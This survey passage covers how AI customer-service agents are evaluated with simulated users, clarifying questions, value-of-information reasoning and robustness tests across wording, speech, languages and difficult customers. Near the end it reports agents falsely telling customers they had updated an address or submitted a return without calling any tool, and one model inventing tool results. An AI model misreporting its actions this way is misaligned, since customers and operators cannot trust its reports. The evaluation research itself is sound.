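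Varying the customer's replies can expose weaknesses that ordinary simulations miss. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) saved the state of a conversation at a point where a different reply might change what the agent did next. They generated three alternative replies, chose the one least like the original, and continued from there. An agent built on GPT-OSS-120B failed at least once on 40 airline tasks when each task had six ordinary runs, and on 43 when four of those runs were replaced with these continuations.

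The simulator may have caused some of those extra failures. Nakash and colleagues used a language model to check the customers' messages, and it flagged about 25% of the alternative replies and 28% of the original replies as missing the intent of the task. These rates are much higher than the share of conversations that human reviewers considered ruined, partly because a customer can stray from the task for one message and then return to it. A tester should therefore check that the customer was still asking for the same thing before counting a failure against the agent.

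## Requests that leave the user's intent unclear

The simulated customers in these tests usually start with a definite request, but real customers can be much vaguer. Suppose Maya Lind writes only "The headphones are wrong" to a shop that offers refunds, exchanges and replacement parts. She might want any of the three. The agent can guess, or it can ask and take up more of her time.

### Hidden intents and beliefs

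A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes a series of decisions by someone who can't see everything that matters. Applied to a conversation, its main parts are:

- The state, s, contains the user's intent, which the agent can't see, and the conversation so far, which it can.
- The action, a, is the agent's next move, such as asking a question or issuing a refund.
- The transition rule, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action.
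- The observation, o, is what the agent learns next, usually the user's reply. The probability of each reply depends on the user's intent and the agent's question.
- The reward, R(s, a), measures how good an action is in a given state. Wrong refunds and tiresome questions have negative rewards, or costs.

Because the agent can't see Maya's intent, it works from a belief, b, which assigns a probability to each possible intent. When it asks a question a and receives a reply o, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

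b′(i) = P(o | i, a) b(i) / Σⱼ P(o | j, a) b(j)

The agent multiplies the probability it gives each intent i by the chance that a customer with that intent would give this reply. It then divides each product by the sum over all intents, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to Maya wanting a refund, 0.3 to an exchange and 0.2 to a replacement part. It asks what is wrong with the headphones, and she replies that the left ear pad is torn. The third column gives invented probabilities of that reply for each intent.

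| Intent | Belief before | Chance of this reply | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| Exchange | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.375 |
| Replacement part | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each by 0.32 gives the last column. A refund was the most likely intent and is now the least likely, but the agent's best guess still has only an even chance of being right.

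### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of 10, a question carries a penalty of 1 and the right action carries none. If the agent acts without asking, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for a refund, 7 for an exchange and 8 for a replacement part. If it asks "Would you like a refund, an exchange or a replacement part?" and Maya answers clearly, it can take the right action with a total penalty of 1, which is 4 less than the expected penalty for a refund without asking.

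After the reply about the ear pad, acting on the best guess still has an expected cost of 5, so the agent should ask again. The reply was useful because without it the agent would have issued a refund, which now has an expected cost of 8.75.

If p is the probability the agent assigns to the most likely intent, acting has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), and asking a question that gets a clear answer has a loss of 1. Acting is therefore better when p is above 0.9. In general, if a question has a loss of c and a mistake has a loss of L, the threshold is 1 − c/L. The threshold falls if users answer unclearly. If only half of them give a usable answer, asking prevents only half of the expected loss from acting, so the agent should act when p is above 0.8.

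The form of the question also affects how many questions the agent needs to ask. If it asks "Do you want your money back?", a "yes" identifies the intent, but a "no" leaves a 0.6 probability that the user wants an exchange and a 0.4 probability that they want a replacement part, so a second question is worthwhile. This approach takes 1.5 questions on average, while listing all three options takes one.

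Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this calculation into a procedure for language models. The value of information of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

where V(b) is the expected value of the best action under the current belief, y is a possible answer, and b_y is the belief after that answer. The agent picks the question with the largest VoI(q) − c and asks it if the result is positive. For Maya's first message and the three-way question, V(b) is −5 and the value after a clear answer is 0, so the question is worth 5, or 4 after subtracting its cost.

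The language model estimates the probabilities itself by simulating possible answers and predicting how each would change its belief. Dong and colleagues tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reports enough confidence. The procedure matched or beat the best of these rules in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the rules to each condition.

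It did worse when questions carried a large penalty. At the highest of five penalties in one test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it averaged −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent with accurate beliefs asks only when the benefit of a question outweighs its penalty on average, so the loss suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea and reports more successful tasks with fewer questions than several alternatives. One alternative selects questions by information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. This measure doesn't account for the stakes. If the shop sends the same ear pad for every colour of headphones, asking Maya which colour she has may reduce uncertainty, but her answer can't change which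 ear pad she gets. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) addresses this by having the agent ask only when the answer should both reduce uncertainty and improve its tool calls, since a premature call may be irreversible.

### Finding the intended task among fifteen

In Maya's example, the list of intents is short and the probabilities are given. Dai and colleagues tested how well models narrow down a longer list using only a conversation as evidence. They took tasks from shopping, professional work and command-line coding, and grouped each with 14 similar ones. For shopping, these were other Amazon search results for the same kind of product. For the other two, a language model wrote variants, for example by changing the number of training steps in a programming task.

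The simulated user started with an abstract, moderate or concrete version of the request. For a toy excavator, the abstract version was "I need something to keep him busy." The concrete version mentioned a small child who loves construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys. The simulated user answered only what the assistant asked. After each exchange, a second model, which was given the true task, moved the user's intent towards that task only as far as the conversation justified.

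After each turn, the researchers had the assistant rank the 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread, so it never saw them during the conversation itself. The conversation ended when the assistant committed to a task or reached 15 turns. The assistant succeeded if it ranked the true task first at that point. A random guess would succeed about 7% of the time.

With abstract requests, the 14 models averaged 22% in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. The table also gives their averages for clearer requests.

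| Setting | Abstract | Moderate | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% |
| Professional work | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% |

Making requests more concrete helped a great deal in the two work settings but very little in shopping, probably because similar products differ in details that even the concrete requests leave out. Qwen3.5-35B, the best model on abstract shopping requests, fell from 54% on those to 42% on concrete ones.

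Models also differed in how long they talked before committing. With abstract requests, GPT-5.4 took one or two turns on average, and Qwen3.5-9B took six to eight. Yet their success rates were similar, at 13% and 16% in shopping and 25% each in coding, so asking more questions was not enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest success rate in coding, at 61%.

#### Confidence and correctness

Dai and colleagues also measured how sure the models were. After each turn, they labelled the candidates with letters in random order, asked the model which was the user's task, and read the probability it gave to each letter. They corrected for the model's preference for certain letters by repeating the question without the conversation. The resulting belief has a normalized entropy of

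H = −Σ b(c) log b(c) / log 15

where b(c) is the probability of candidate c. H is 0 when the model puts all its belief on one candidate and 1 when it considers all 15 equally likely. For Maya's three intents, with log 3 in place of log 15, the starting belief has an entropy of 0.94. It falls to 0.89 after she mentions the ear pad, and a clear answer would bring it to 0.

Only five of the models supplied the probabilities needed for this. The researchers called a conversation confident if its final entropy was below the median, which gives four outcomes:

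| | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right task | Confidently correct | Lucky correct |
| Wrong task | Confidently wrong | Honestly uncertain |

GPT-5.4-mini was confidently wrong in 48% of conversations in both work settings. Qwen3.5-397B had the highest share of confidently correct conversations in every setting, but that share never exceeded 27%.

"Confident" means only that the entropy was lower than in half of the conversations. "Honestly uncertain" is too favorable a label, because a model in that cell has still committed to the wrong task. A researcher can see its uncertainty in the probabilities, but the user may see only an offer to go ahead, with no sign of doubt.

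#### People as assistants

To compare models with people, Dai and colleagues used concrete shopping requests for five products. Fifty people each played the assistant in one session, talking with the simulated user for up to 15 turns before ranking the candidate products. They ranked the right product first in 48.0% of sessions. On the same products, the best model, GLM-5.1, did so 36.9% of the time and the median model about 25%. With only 50 human sessions, people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be due to chance, but their lead over the median model is clearer.

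The results depended heavily on the product. Several models identified the dog treats every time, compared with 67% for people. Hardly any model ever identified the travel mug, which people found in 18% of sessions. People did worse than every model on a combined score that rewards ranking the right product highly and subtracts a little for each turn. When people missed the right product, they seem to have ranked it lower than the models did, perhaps because they were less careful in ordering the products below their first choice.

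The researchers then gave the models transcripts of the people's conversations and asked them to rank the products again. The median success rate rose to 49.5%, and eight models beat the people who had held the conversations. The models could often work out the right product from a good conversation but didn't hold such conversations themselves. This test doesn't show whether people asked better questions or just more of them.

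#### Capability and training

More capable models are not always better at finding out what users want, so this test provides information that existing ones don't. In shopping, all 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when the task was fully specified. But when they had to discover the task, the average position of the right product in their rankings ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 0 is last and 1 is first. Capability accounted for 43% of the differences between models on this measure in professional work and 50% in coding. Other consistent differences accounted for another 39% in each setting, though the evidence for these was weaker in professional work.

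The models also ranked in a fairly similar order across the three settings, even after the researchers controlled for capability. The evidence is suggestive, but the 14 models come from only a few companies, and the capability scores for the two work settings came from a public leaderboard rather than the researchers' own runs.

Dai and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on shopping conversations. Training on 500 successful examples raised its success rate with abstract requests from 15.2% to 19.6%. A separate version, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for ranking the right product highly, reached 23.6%. Reinforcement learning also cut confidently wrong outcomes from 53% to 19%. Most of these became uncertain outcomes, so the model still made many mistakes but was less confident in them. On the five products from the human comparison, this version scored 27.5%, about the same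 as the original model's 26.6%.

#### How far the results apply

The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available. A model that reasons through a request before replying might detect what is missing, and newer models are now available. A shop's agent would also have more information, since it could look up what Maya bought.

The simulated user also affects the scores. When the researchers stopped updating its intent during the conversation and let it answer from its concrete request, GPT-5.4's combined score rose from about 1.0 to 1.2 and it needed fewer turns. In a check with real people who were thinking of products they had already bought, three models averaged 41% with people and 42% with simulated users. GPT-5.4's own scores differed more, at 50% with people and 37% with the simulator, although both figures are imprecise. All the participants knew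 exactly which product they meant, so the check did not test whether the simulator resembles people with abstract requests.

### Recognising when to ask

Dai and colleagues told their assistants to ask when something was unclear. To see how much such instructions matter, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, used 500 real software problems and had a language model write a shortened version of each that left out important details. They compared coding agents in three settings:

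- Full: the agent received the original description.
- Hidden: it received only the shortened version.
- Interaction: it received the shortened version and had to put questions to a simulated user who had the original.

Asking questions helped every model. In the interaction setting, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54% as many.

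In another test, the agents received either a complete or an incomplete description at random and could choose whether to ask. The table shows first how often they failed to ask when the description was incomplete, then how often they asked unnecessarily when it was complete.

| Model | Told it could ask if anything was unclear | Told that asking was critical to success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 18% / 3% |
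| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 10% / 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The stronger instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything, while DeepSeek almost stopped asking. An operator therefore can't assume that adding "ask if unsure" to a prompt will work. The operator has to test it with both complete and incomplete requests. These models are old, but the test would suit newer ones.

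The number of questions a model asked was a poor measure of their quality. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.0 questions and obtained almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder, which averaged 6.0. Claude Sonnet 4 examined the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. A shop's agent can do the same by verifying Maya's identity and opening her order before asking which headphones she means.

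#### Users who don't give a clear answer

The user in *Ambig-SWE* is cooperative. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of simulated user, producing 6,120 short conversations. The users reply precisely, vaguely, off topic, inconsistently or with factual errors, or refuse to clarify. At each turn, the model must either ask a clarifying question or answer the request. The benchmark counts answering as correct once the user has replied precisely or refused to clarify, and asking another question as correct after any other kind of reply.

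Ten models had average scores between 58% and 77%. Most did worse as conversations went on, and Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87% at the first turn to 21% at the third. Luo and colleagues conclude that models answer too early. But many also kept questioning users who had refused to clarify. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice with these users only 14.5% of the time.

When a user refuses to clarify a request, a general assistant can still answer by covering several possibilities ("If you mean X, then…"). But Maya's refusal to say what she wants doesn't give a shop's agent permission to refund her. The agent can explain the options without changing any records, or transfer her.

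Luo and colleagues improved two small models by splitting the decision of whether to ask into steps. Each model listed which details were present, missing or contradictory, predicted what kind of user it was talking to, and then decided. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 71% to 88% and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 58% to 88%. The models chose from the same six kinds of user that the researchers had used to build the test, which probably helped. Without that step, Qwen still scored 81.5%, so listing the details explicitly seems useful in itself.

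The simulated user's instructions also affect which questions work. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the simulated user must answer only the point asked about and push back on vague questions such as "more details?". A real customer might answer the same question by explaining everything. An agent trained with this simulator could learn to ask three narrow questions when one broad question would do.

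#### Which details to ask about

In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) assigned each detail missing from a request one of three levels of importance. For "Locate the best yoga class in my city," the city is essential, while the meaning of "best" is only a preference. They trained a small model to ask one question at a time and suggest possible answers. The model recovered over 70% of the most important details.

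They also report that the model correctly judged whether a task was vague more than 85% of the time. But 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a model that called every task vague would have scored 88%.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the missing detail either. Maya may know only that the headphones hurt, not that the shop sells softer ear pads. A question that lists her options can help her form an intent. A model that treats the user's intent as hidden but fixed leaves this process out. *When to Act, When to Wait* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied it in 4,800 simulated conversations. Agents that lacked 40–60% of the user's profile sometimes did better than agents with all of it, perhaps because they explored more and assumed less. The finding needs testing with people, because GPT-4o-mini played the users and wrote the "inner thoughts" that showed whether their goals had become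 clearer.

### The burden of questions

The main objection to asking is that it gives the customer more work. Someone who wants $80 back may give up after the fourth question, and a badly timed question burdens them beyond the time it takes to answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier workplace studies in which the effect of an interruption on a task depended on its timing. Dong and colleagues add that too many questions can erode trust, and that answering some of them means revealing sensitive information. However, the higher satisfaction in Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that users don't always mind being asked.

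One reply is to assign a penalty to each question, as in the calculation for Maya. With a penalty of 1, the agent asks when its confidence is below 90%, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is below 70%. The right penalty is hard to find. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, although a fifth question is probably more annoying than a first, and they leave a better measure to future research with users. A shop could start by counting how many customers leave after each question.

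The agent can also prefer steps that are easy to undo. If a mistake has a penalty of 2 instead of 10, the confidence the agent needs before acting falls to 50%. For example, it can send Maya a link to the returns page, which she can ignore if she wants an ear pad. The agent also has to consider how easily the customer can undo the step. A shop can cancel an exchange in seconds, but Maya may already have posted her headphones back.

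A third reply is to ask for confirmation only before consequential actions. Maya's shop already requires a "yes" before any change to its records, so the agent could propose the most likely action and let her correct it. Suppose a confirmation also carries a penalty of 1. Asking what she wants and then confirming it gives a total of 2. Proposing a refund gives a total of 1 if she wants one. If she asks for an ear pad instead, the agent has to confirm that as well, for a total of 2. If there is an even chance that she wants a refund, the average is 1.5, lower than the 2 for asking first.

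The saving depends on Maya reading the proposal. If she mistakenly accepts a proportion r of wrong proposals, the average cost becomes 1.5 + 4.5r, and asking first has a lower average cost once r exceeds about 11%. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment accepted faulty recommendations far more often than that. Maya's rate should be lower, because those faults were harder to spot than a refund offered in place of an ear pad. But a shop would have to measure the rate before relying on her to catch wrong guesses.

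## Changes in wording and user behaviour that leave the goal unchanged

Maya Lind can ask for the same refund in many ways. She may mistype a word, phone from a noisy street, write in Thai, chat about her holiday or lose her temper. The shop owes her the refund in every case, so a robust agent gives her the same result, but it also detects when a small difference in her message means that she wants something else.

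### Two relations that define robustness

Let x be a conversation, G(x) its correct outcome and F(x) the outcome that the agent brings about. An outcome consists of the final records and the steps that led to them. Suppose a small change turns x into x′. A robust agent satisfies two relations:

- Should-not-change: if G(x′) = G(x), then F(x′) = F(x).
- Should-change: if G(x′) ≠ G(x), then F(x′) ≠ F(x).

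An agent that breaks the should-not-change relation is over-sensitive. For example, it might handle "I'd like a refund for my headphones" correctly but transfer Maya to an employee when she types "refnd". An agent that breaks the should-change relation is over-stable. If Maya writes "Don't refund the headphones, just send me a new ear pad" and the agent proposes a refund, it has probably reacted to "refund" and "headphones" and missed the "don't".

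The size of an edit doesn't determine which relation applies. Typing "refnd" for "refund" is harmless, but if Maya makes an equally small slip and types order 5531 instead of 5513, she refers to a different order. The agent should then tell her that the order doesn't match her account.

A tester who knows whether the outcome should change can check either relation without an answer key. However, an agent that transfers every customer always satisfies the should-not-change relation, so the tester also needs to know how often the agent succeeds. Because agents vary between runs, testers compare success rates over many conversations.

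Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested dialogue models for over-sensitivity by swapping neighbouring words, dropping common ones, paraphrasing sentences and adding grammatical errors. They tested for over-stability by inserting negations and replacing words with their opposites. The models had both weaknesses, and further training on altered examples made them more robust.

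*CoCo* (Li, Yavuz and colleagues, 2020) tested dialogue state trackers by changing what the user asked for and generating a new message to match. This lowered the trackers' joint goal accuracy by up to 30.8 percentage points, while paraphrasing the original message lowered it by at most 2. The trackers therefore handled new wording much better than new requests. *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2021) added simulated mishearings and hesitations.

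### The same request spread over several messages

Those tests altered one message at a time, but customers also differ in when they mention things. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and calling software functions, and split each into small pieces of information. They then compared three ways of giving a model the same task:

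- Full: the original instruction in one message.
- Concatenated: all the pieces as a list in one message.
- Sharded: a simulated user reveals at most one piece per message.

The 15 models kept about 95% of their original performance on the concatenated version, so the rewording did little harm, but their performance fell by 39% on average on the sharded version. Their best runs got only somewhat worse, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often filled in missing details with early guesses, produced a complete answer and kept it even when later messages contradicted those guesses. Repeating all the information at the end recovered only part of the loss.

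These models are old, and the simulated user gave its information piece by piece whether or not the model asked good questions. An agent that must collect a postcode and an order number before it can act also has fewer chances to guess. But the result is a reason to test separately whether the order in which a customer mentions things affects the agent.

### Speech and background noise

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned the airline, retail and telecom tasks of *τ²-bench* into phone calls, keeping the tasks, policies and tools the same. A language model wrote the caller's words, including fillers such as "um", and a text-to-speech program read them aloud. In the "clean" condition, callers had American accents, the line was quiet and nobody interrupted. The "realistic" condition added other accents, street noise, brief losses of audio, interruptions, coughs and remarks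 to someone else in the room.

The three voice agents, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, completed 31%, 49% and 51% of tasks in clean conditions and 26%, 35% and 38% in realistic ones. GPT-5 completed 85% in text. The gap between GPT-5 and the voice agents reflects a difference in models as well as in medium, since GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers and a voice agent has to reply within a second or so. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, completed 54% in text, close to the best voice agents in clean conditions. The drop from clean to realistic conditions is a better test of whether performance holds when the goal is unchanged, because it compares each agent with itself.

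On the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added each kind of difficulty separately. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Agent | Clean | Noise only | Accents only | Interruptions and stray sounds only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 40% | 44% | 33% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 71% | 67% | 60% | 57% | 45% |
| xAI | 48% | 46% | 30% | 52% | 39% |

Accents lowered performance the most on average, but only because of xAI's large drop. Interruptions and stray sounds affected the other two agents more than accents did. The xAI agent also did better with all the difficulties combined than with accents alone, which suggests that chance plays a part in the smaller differences. A speech program generated the accents, so the results show that an agent may serve some callers worse than others, but not how much worse.

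Some of the failures came from over-sensitivity. An agent should keep talking when a caller coughs, murmurs "mm-hmm" or says "hold on" to someone else. OpenAI's agent ignored such sounds only 6% of the time, and the other two agents ignored them just over half the time.

Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls, chosen from tasks that agents could do in writing or in clean conditions. They blamed the agent rather than the simulated caller for 79% of failures in one group and 90% in the other. The most common obstacle was verifying the caller's identity, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out. Agents also failed in other ways. For example, one told a caller that it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't called any tool.

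Sierra's *τ-voice*, a later progress report, says the best voice agent scored 67% in April 2026, up 29 points in about two months. It attributes the gain to a voice model that reasons before it speaks. If that explanation is right, much of the earlier gap came from weak reasoning rather than poor speech recognition.

### Other languages

Changing the language also leaves the goal unchanged, though it can affect more than the conversation. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated parts of *τ²-bench* into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. Software converted translated values back into English before each tool ran, so the expected final records stayed equivalent. The table gives average success rates across languages and models.

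| What the agent encountered in the other language | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (English throughout) | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The tool descriptions | 55% |
| The conversation, tools, policy and records | 51% |

On average, agents did almost as well in non-English conversations as in English ones when their instructions and tools stayed in English. When everything was translated, success ranged from 45% in Thai to 58% in Mandarin. Qwen3-235B completed 59% of retail tasks in English but 25% in the fully translated versions, so an English score can be a poor predictor of performance in another language. A shop serving customers in Thai might therefore do better to keep its policy in English, though it would have to test Thai separately.

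The comparison has some flaws. Only two of the three models were tested with translated tool descriptions. The simulated customer also had to speak the other language, and its mistakes can lower an agent's score. Nguyen and colleagues tested the agents before making 2,894 corrections to the translations. But native speakers reviewed 1,004 translations and found only four errors serious enough to change the correct action or result, so mistranslation probably explains only a small part of the decline.

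### Four kinds of difficult user

A difficult user has a legitimate goal but makes it harder to reach. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew on marketing research and real chat logs to define four such behaviours:

- Unavailable service: the user also asks for something the tools can't do, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option.
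- Digression: the user brings up unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them.
- Impatience: the user urges, threatens or abuses the agent after a failure or delay, and stays cynical afterwards.
- Incomplete utterances: the user writes "Book train, 2", or sends a message before finishing it.

Asking for an unavailable service adds a wish, but nobody can fulfil it, so the correct final records remain the same.

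A difficult simulated user can easily leave out essential information, and the agent would then fail through no fault of its own. To prevent this, the simulator splits the user's goal into pieces of information and uses a tracker to record which ones the agent has received. If the simulated user tries to leave before the agent has them all, the tracker makes it supply the missing pieces. When a message breaks off halfway, the tracker marks the lost part as unsent so that the user brings it up again. Another check keeps the user from leaving while the agent still has to act or is waiting for a confirmation. Finally, a language model checks the whole conversation, and the program reruns it if any necessary information is missing.

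The table shows the success rates on *τ-bench*.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |

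Digression was the most harmful. Across *τ-bench* and a set of MultiWOZ booking tasks, it cut success by 29% on average compared with a cooperative user. Agents more often failed to make a necessary tool call, apparently because the small talk distracted them.

The other behaviours caused failures in different ways. When users requested an unavailable service, some agents repeatedly looked up the same tool documentation, and Qwen3-235B invented tool results. With impatient users, the agents apologised much more, which used up steps. After incomplete messages, agents often invented argument names in MultiWOZ, where they had to look up how each tool worked. They almost never did so in *τ-bench*, where the prompt contained the full tool descriptions.

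Agents did worse when user behaviours were combined. GPT-4.1 mini handled each behaviour well separately, but its success on *τ-bench* fell from 45.5% to 33.8% when the user was both impatient and digressive. Simply telling a model to act like a difficult user usually had less effect.

Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on conversations with cooperative MultiWOZ users. It completed 92% of tasks for such users but 61% for users who also asked for unavailable services. Adding equal amounts of each difficult behaviour to the training data raised the success rate with the latter group to 86% without hurting performance with cooperative users.

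### Searching for the hardest valid user

A designer who writes four difficult behaviours tests only the difficulties they thought of. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses software to search for others. "Adversarial" refers to the search, since the simulated users pursue only what their original instruction asks for.

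StressSim, a user simulator, builds each message in three stages. A goal tracker splits the user's instruction into objectives and marks each as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error. A planner reads the conversation and this list, then decides what the user should reveal or ask next, what tone to use, what deliberate mistake to make, if any, and whether to end the conversation. An utterance generator receives only the plan and turns it into a message.

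The search changes just one thing, the written instruction that tells the planner how to be difficult. StressSim tries several instructions on a task, keeps those that cause the most trouble, and has a language model rewrite them after studying where the agent went wrong. It repeats this for four rounds, using 20 conversations per task. The score for a conversation is

R = −(average of S₁, …, Sₘ) − β(1 − C)

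where each S is 1 if the agent completed that part of the task and 0 if it didn't, and C is 1 if the user's behaviour was valid and 0 otherwise. Sharma and colleagues set β to 5. A valid conversation therefore scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one between −6 and −5, so the search can't gain anything by making the user cheat.

A user counts as valid only if they state or confirm every necessary piece of information before the agent supplies it. A language model also judges whether the user sounds natural, stays consistent, lets the task progress, avoids excessive repetition and pursues the goal.

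Sharma and colleagues compared StressSim with a standard simulated user and with hand-written users based on Shim and colleagues' four behaviours. They ran each of 50 tasks five times per test and counted only valid conversations. The table shows pass^4, the chance that an agent succeeds in four out of four attempts at a task.

| Test | Agent | Standard user | Hardest hand-written user | StressSim |
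|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| Retail | Kimi K2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 |
| Airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 |
| Airline | Kimi K2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 |
| MultiWOZ | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 |
| MultiWOZ | Kimi K2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 |

On MultiWOZ, the hand-written user who asks for unavailable services was much harder than anything the search found. The researchers attribute this to the user straying from its goal more often. That explanation fits the Kimi results, where 84% of the hand-written user's first attempts were valid, compared with 94% for StressSim. It doesn't fit the Gemini results, where 98% of the hand-written user's first attempts were valid. The search missed a difficulty that the hand-written user already included.

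Pass^4 also makes the decline look steeper than it would be for a customer who asks once. Gemini's pass^4 on retail fell by 69%, but its success rate on a single attempt fell by about 36%, from 59% to 38%. All the agents ran with low reasoning effort, so they might have done better at a higher setting.

On retail tasks, the most common tactic the search found was to reveal information in stages, which appeared in about a third of the planner's instructions. This tactic resembles the sharded instructions of Laban and colleagues. Other tactics involved several items or actions at once, or a change of mind just before the final confirmation.

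### Customers who ask why or leave early

Some ordinary customer habits cause trouble only after the agent has made the right decision. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 132 customer-service cases based on the company guidelines in the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*. A neutral customer and eight customers with particular habits brought each case to the agent. For each case, all nine customers started from the same opening and first reply, so later differences came from how the customer and the agent continued.

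To complete a case, an agent had to make the lookups the policy required, reach the right decision, carry it out and end the conversation properly. Fourteen models completed an average of 72.5% of cases with the neutral customer. The average was 7.5 points lower with customers who wanted the reason for the outcome and 7.2 points lower with those who gave up easily. It was 4.6 points lower with customers who asked several questions at once, though reviewers of the simulation judged that 14% of these customers had not behaved as intended. It was almost the same with customers who became frustrated after a refusal.

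With customers who wanted reasons, agents made wrong decisions about as often as with neutral customers, but more conversations ended badly. When a customer asked why a problem had occurred, many agents replied that they couldn't see the cause and offered a manager, even though they had already approved and carried out the request. Some policies allowed agents to offer a manager after refusing a request but required them to close the case after approving one. In approved cases under these policies, agents transferred 31% of customers who wanted reasons to a manager, compared with 4% of neutral customers. Even GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models, completed 72% of cases with customers who wanted reasons, compared with 88% with neutral customers.

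The customer who gave up easily left as soon as the agent refused the request. Some policies required the agent to take a callback number and notify a manager after a refusal, but the customer had left before it could do either. Completion in these cases fell from 72% to 48%.

Deng and colleagues chose the cases and customers partly because a pilot run showed that the customer's behaviour could affect the result, so these differences are probably larger than they would be in a shop's ordinary traffic.

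### When a difficult user is a fair test

Users who leave early pose a problem for all such tests. If Maya says "never mind" and closes the chat, she may have dropped her request, in which case the goal state should change too. But if the agent could have asked for her number in the same message as the refusal, it missed a chance to keep her in the chat.

A difficult user gives a fair test if the original goal state is still correct, the agent can get every fact it needs before it has to act, and an agent that follows the policy can finish the task. Real customers should also behave that way at least occasionally. Some versions of Maya's refund fall close to the line:

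| Maya's behaviour | Is a refund still the correct goal state? |
|---|---|
| She gives her order number only when the agent asks for it. | Yes. The agent can obtain it with one question. |
| She types 5531 and corrects herself when the agent finds no match. | Yes. She supplies the right number before any money moves. |
| She answers "whatever" to the request for a "yes", then "yes" when the agent asks again. | Yes. The agent has to ask twice. |
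| She answers "whatever" every time. | No. The policy forbids a refund without an explicit "yes". |
| She says "cancel that" just before the agent issues the refund. | No. She has withdrawn her consent. |

An agent that had learned to ignore every sign of impatience or hesitation might refund her in the last two cases. Tests with difficult users mostly check that the agent's behaviour doesn't change when it shouldn't, so testers also need cases like these to find out whether the agent has become over-stable.

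StressSim's validity rules exclude a user who blocks progress or withholds a necessary fact, but they don't require the user to give that fact before the agent needs it. In one conversation, the user had booked a restaurant table for Sunday and also wanted a train on Monday. The user asked what time was available after 16:45 on Monday without mentioning the train, and the agent, GPT-5.4 nano, moved the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. The user worded the question badly and clarified it only in the next message, but the test is still fair because the agent could have asked what the user meant before changing a confirmed booking.

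Other failures are unambiguous. In one, a customer clearly confirmed that they wanted to return a kettle and a keyboard. Kimi K2.6 told the customer that it had submitted the return, but it never called the return tool.

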